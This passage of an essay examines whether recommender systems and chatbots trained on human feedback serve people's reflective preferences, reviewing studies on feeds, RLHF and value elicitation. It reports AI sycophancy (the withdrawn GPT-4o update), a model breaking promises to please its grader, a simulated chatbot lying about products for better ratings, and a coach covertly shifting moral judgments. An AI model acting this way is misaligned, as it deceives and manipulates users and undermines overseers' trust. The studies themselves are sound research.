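Researchers can also build a recommender system on stated preferences and see how people respond to it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) is probably the closest thing to a direct test of Hoang's idea. The researchers first had 898 people rate how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. The second question is very close to asking what people would prefer to prefer. They then trained models on these answers to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

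In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 articles and then received one recommendation. Models predicted which article each person would actually want most and which they would ideally want most. Some people were recommended the first, some the second, and a control group got a random article. The key comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had not chosen it.

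| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

So people clicked less and enjoyed themselves less, but thought that they had gained more. They also said they would pay 19% more for the service, though they were not charged. The experiment also bears on the impossibility results about inferring preferences from behaviour. The models inferred what new participants ideally wanted to read from their reactions alone, using other people's answers to learn how reactions relate to ideals. This still requires an assumption that behaviour alone cannot supply, but it is the fairly modest one that people's answers about their ideals are meaningful.

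It is harder to say how much these results mean. If Nadia says she would ideally read about personal finance because it sounds sensible, she may say the article left her better off for the same reason. Her report of the outcome would then be distorted in the same way as the answer that produced the recommendation. The drop in enjoyment also deserves some weight, since people presumably want, on reflection, to enjoy their evenings. Reading one article in one sitting is also very different from using YouTube for a year.

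Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people need help to work out what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes 48% of the time, preferred a baseline feed 29% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. When people filled in structured settings by hand instead, the split was 33% to 28%, which is indistinguishable from no preference.

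Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, put the prompts inside the feed. If someone watches several video-game clips on YouTube Shorts and then dislikes one, their browser extension might offer to show fewer. It then removes and inserts videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's algorithm learns the new preference. Fifteen people took part in a ten-day study. Those who received the prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative. About 49% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% in the other group.

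The second result is partly built in, because the extension inserts what people ask for. More interestingly, the wanted videos took up 59% of the viewing time, more than their share of the feed, which suggests that people weren't just asking for worthy videos and then skipping them. The two groups also rated their versions of the extension about equally easy to use, so the prompts do not seem to have bothered people much, though 15 participants are too few to be sure.

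### When the stated preference is the partisan one

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues found a smaller gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. The algorithm did worse than the chronological list only among political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. So for most of what people saw, ranking by engagement did not go against their stated wishes.

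Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. In an earlier study of Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that stated preferences made people's feeds less exclusive by race and religion, so politics may be a special case. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side.

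Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side might be partly deliberate. That would count against the expectation that reflection makes people fairer, since a viewer could think it over calmly and still want to see less of the other party. Answering twenty survey questions in a row may hardly count as reflection, and a better-informed viewer might want to know what their opponents believe. But the survey gives no evidence that they would, and a designer who assumed so would be substituting a view of what people ought to want for evidence of what they do want.

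People answer differently when asked to choose for somebody else. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 put together a news feed for an imaginary person, partly so that they would worry less about looking good. These feeds drew on more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. However, Kim and colleagues had picked participants who already showed a gap between what they said and what they did, so the experiment can't show how common the gap is. People choosing for somebody else may also pick what they think is good for that person rather than what that person would want.

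The design of the largest field experiment did not take users' wishes into account. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It used five algorithms that researchers had chosen to reduce hostility or add reliable news. Together the algorithms reduced a measure of political hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being did not measurably change. A feed can evidently improve by the experts' standard without seeming better to its users, which is a reason to distinguish that standard from users' volitions.

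### What the platforms ask

Companies already survey their users on a larger scale than academics can. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears between videos and asks how well the last one matched the viewer's interests. Meta trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. The test did not show the kind of trade-off that Khambatta and colleagues found, perhaps because the question is so undemanding. Nadia can truthfully answer at midnight that the cat videos match her interests very well, but she would only be stating the momentary preference that her behavior already reveals.

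*Retentive Relevance*, presented in 2026 by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, compared three survey questions. The team asked some users whether a video was worth their time, others whether it matched their interests, and others how likely they were to come back for more like it. The 63,708 answers to the last question best predicted whether people returned the next day. When Meta used this question to adjust the ranking in a 14-day test, both engagement and retention improved.

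Asking viewers how likely they are to return is probably the wrong choice for volition learning. Someone who regrets a habit and knows they won't break it should answer "very likely", and the system will then serve them more of it. Bakhshi and colleagues found the predictor of retention they were looking for, but retention is what the company wants from the viewer. "Was this video worth your time?" at least invites the viewer to reflect.

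Retention over a longer period might be a better guide, since people may eventually leave a service that they regret using. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a collection of lessons from industry, includes evidence that signals of content quality can lower predicted engagement and still raise long-term retention. One change at Meta reduced the time people spent at first, but after a year they were spending more time than the control group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users put more effort into refining their queries, which could be mistaken for engagement, and then gradually came back less. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size, so a 14-day test would miss most of it. But even a test that ran for years would count Nadia as a satisfied customer if she kept coming back every night despite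 regretting it the next morning.

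## Does training on human feedback capture what people would want on reflection?

Chatbots raise the same problem as recommender systems, because companies train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company starts with a model trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then trains it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The company fits a reward model to these choices, typically using the Bradley–Terry formula. This second network predicts how highly people would rate any answer. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

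The reward model has a narrower role than Charlie, since it usually scores answers to prompts rather than states of the world. It also tends to pool everyone's choices into one score, whereas Hoang wanted a model of each person and an explicit rule for combining them. Training then exaggerates any tendency in those choices. If people pick a flattering answer over a blunt one 73 times in 100, the flattering answer scores one point higher, and a chatbot trained hard enough to maximise its score will flatter nearly every time.

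Most of these choices are quick, and people usually make them before they have acted on the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job, for example, rates the reply before quitting. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that such a rating is partly a forecast of how things will turn out, and that the chatbot's answer can influence this forecast.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

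In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

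The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including this one and better use of memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was probably one cause among several.

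The users who tried OpenAI's GPT‑4o update before its release liked it, and the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, and it sided with the users. In Hoang's terms, it trusted many people's momentary preferences over something closer to considered judgments from a few. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help, though users may be very satisfied with a chatbot that has flattered them for a year.

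### Do people reward flattery?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that people's preference for flattering answers, passed on through training, only partly explains sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured the sycophancy of three small open models after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, how often it agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on agreement with opinions, came in a later stage that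 rewards answers a program can check.

The benchmarks are imperfect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark that uses pushback, notes that the benchmark varies the timing and strength of the pushback at once, which makes it hard to tell which changed an answer. This matters less when comparing stages of the same model, since each stage faces the same flaw. A more important limit is that these models learned from published datasets, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of what live thumbs-up data did to ChatGPT.

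In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human choices in three datasets. They graded how strongly each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table gives the percentage of choices in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

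| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF (crdworkers acting as the user) | Chatbot Arena (users voting on answers) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people leaned only slightly towards validation, and often did so where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured validation of bad moral claims. In Community Alignment, which researchers designed to study people's values, the preference slightly reversed. This difference is roughly what one would expect if people judge more strictly when they have values in mind than when they pick the answer they like, but the datasets also contain different conversations, which may explain part of it.

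Personalisation had a larger effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models. This complicates volition learning, because a machine can't work out Nadia's volition without knowing a good deal about her, and that kind of knowledge makes current models more likely to agree with her when she is wrong.

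Even if raters don't reward flattery much, users seem to dislike its absence. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 398 people either discuss policy with a chatbot or get its feedback on their emails, with the chatbot following one of four sets of instructions. On a separate test of truthfulness under pressure, the version told to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9%, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the one with no special instructions.

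Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. People seem to prefer one assistant but want to prefer another, as with the cat videos and the mathematics videos. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the participants never saw the accuracy scores and may have objected to the chatbot's manner more than its honesty.

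Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to attend to its grader instead of its users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

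### Feedback after the consequences

Feedback can mislead when people give it before seeing the consequences of the advice they received. Collecting it later could fix this, but real consequences take time, and it would be unethical to let people suffer from bad advice just to record their complaints. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences.

In their main example, a customer shops for a product, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase is worth 1. If no television in the shop has 8K, an honest chatbot leaves the customer with 0. A dishonest chatbot says that one of them does, so the customer buys it, expecting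 a value near 1, and gets −1. A customer who rates the chatbot before the television arrives will prefer the dishonest one.

Liang and colleagues call their remedy reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. It judges which of two conversations was better only after learning whether the product meets the requirement. The chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making the customer more optimistic, so it has no incentive to try. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

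They then asked 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, the first group would have been better off buying nothing, but their initial ratings did not reflect this. A language model supplied the training feedback for both chatbots, so the experiment shows that the timing of feedback matters, but not how well either method would work with human raters.

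Hindsight provides missing information, which is enough for a case like Fred's, where someone asks for the wrong box. It doesn't test whether the customer would still want the goal on reflection, because the experimenters assigned the goal and kept it fixed. Nadia's case is harder to simulate because the simulator would have to predict whether she will regret at 7 a.m. a video she watched at 2 a.m. Building a simulator that could do this reliably would require solving much of the volition learning problem, so it would be easier to ask Nadia herself the next morning.

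### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people about their reasons instead of having them compare answers. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as how to deal with a 10-year-old who won't do his homework. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider and what they paid attention to in similar choices of their own, then summarised the result on a "values card". The interview was meant to find the values behind slogans, so someone who began with "abortion is murder" might end with a card about helping a person find wiser people to talk to.

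Participants then read short stories about a character who moves from one value to another, and said whether the character had become wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

The votes form a "moral graph", with an arrow from one value to another wherever a majority thought the second wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with the PageRank algorithm, so if people think A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the votes for A. The process produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair.

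This comes closer to volitions than comparing answers does, because people judge directly whether a change of mind is an improvement. People can also recognise an improvement they hadn't thought of themselves, which is what Yudkowsky meant by a short distance. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories, under instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway the votes. One could test this by writing an equally good story for the opposite change and showing it to a different group. If majorities approved of both changes, the votes would mostly measure the quality of the stories. The three also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody knew whether people would like the result.

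### Bringing people to agree with their better selves

Suppose a machine does work out Nadia's volition, and she disagrees with it. Hoang calls the problem of getting her to accept it the individual improvement problem. He regards it as mostly a problem for psychology, though he thinks educational feedback from algorithms may be essential.

Naveed and Fain's experiment illustrates some of the difficulty. People who discussed policy with the accurate chatbot were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the ordinary version. But the chatbot's instructions made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, and people found the accurate version less satisfying.

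A more persuasive chatbot would create a different problem. The 2026 paper *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, whose title states its main finding, used a chatbot instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach. People rated an immoral event from 1 to 9. If their rating was below 5, the chatbot was to push it up by raising more serious ethical considerations, and if it was above 5, to push it down. The chatbot was told not to reveal the direction, and its instructions described the goal as making the rating "more justified and more reflective". Someone who started at 4 could therefore end up with a higher rating than someone who started at 6, after both had thoughtful conversations with the same coach.

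A system may create the volitions it is meant to discover. If YouTube predicts that a user would, on reflection, want mathematics videos, and then spends a month persuading her to want them, her agreement will seem to confirm the prediction. But it is weak evidence, because equally good persuasion could have led her to agree that she wanted videos on another subject.

The system might even have an incentive to change Nadia's mind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider an AI whose reward depends on the user's current request, and which tries to maximise its total reward over time. Suppose it earns 5 points an evening when Nadia asks for mathematics, because good lectures are hard to find, and 8 when she asks for cats. It can then gain 3 points an evening by getting her to ask for cats instead, so it has an incentive to manipulate her even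 if nobody intended it to.

A company could at least record its prediction before trying to influence Nadia. It could then compare her with similar viewers who had time to reflect without coaching, or who heard the case for the other side. If people's conclusions depend on which coach they had, their agreement is poor evidence of a volition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing the incentive itself by having the AI rank better and worse ways of meeting a given series of requests, without preferring one series to another. They admit it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

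### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences may be incomplete, change with the context or be morally unacceptable. Using a single reward score also assumes that people are willing to trade all their values against one another. They usually are when they buy groceries or plan a trip, but not when they face a serious moral dilemma. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people each AI system affects negotiate and agree on norms suited to its social role, and that the system follow those norms. A general-purpose assistant would then aim to act as a good assistant would.

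This has some appeal in Nadia's case. A good human assistant who knew that she wanted to be asleep by midnight would know to stop handing her videos, even without a theory of her idealised self. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also disagree with Hoang less than it first appears, because they recommend following people's informed, reflective preferences where possible. Norms are most useful where reflection gives no answer or several. Some of the researchers behind this proposal and the moral graph have since collaborated on *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick models of value".

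A defender of preference learning could reply that if the people affected are to agree on norms, someone must collect and combine their judgments, which may be just as hasty or open to manipulation as their judgments about videos. Volition learning would then still be needed to find out which norms people would endorse on reflection. That might be an easier problem, since people can debate norms in public and probably hold steadier views about how an assistant should behave than about what to watch. The defender could add that an AI can learn preferences without maximising one fixed score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that an AI that remains uncertain about what it should maximise may avoid some of the bad incentives.

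AI companies already write norms for their models, though mostly without negotiating them with the public. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Anthropic developed a method in which a language model uses a written constitution to compare answers, and the comparisons become training data. Klingefjord and colleagues object that such principles are often too vague to decide particular cases. A version of the constitution based on public input, for example, included the instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

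A clear norm doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because it had no test that would have shown how far the model fell short. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and began to add sycophancy tests to its release process. These tests are easiest to write when the user is wrong about a fact. If Nadia tells a chatbot that she deserves another hour of cat videos, a tester can't decide whether the chatbot should agree without some view of what she would want on reflection.
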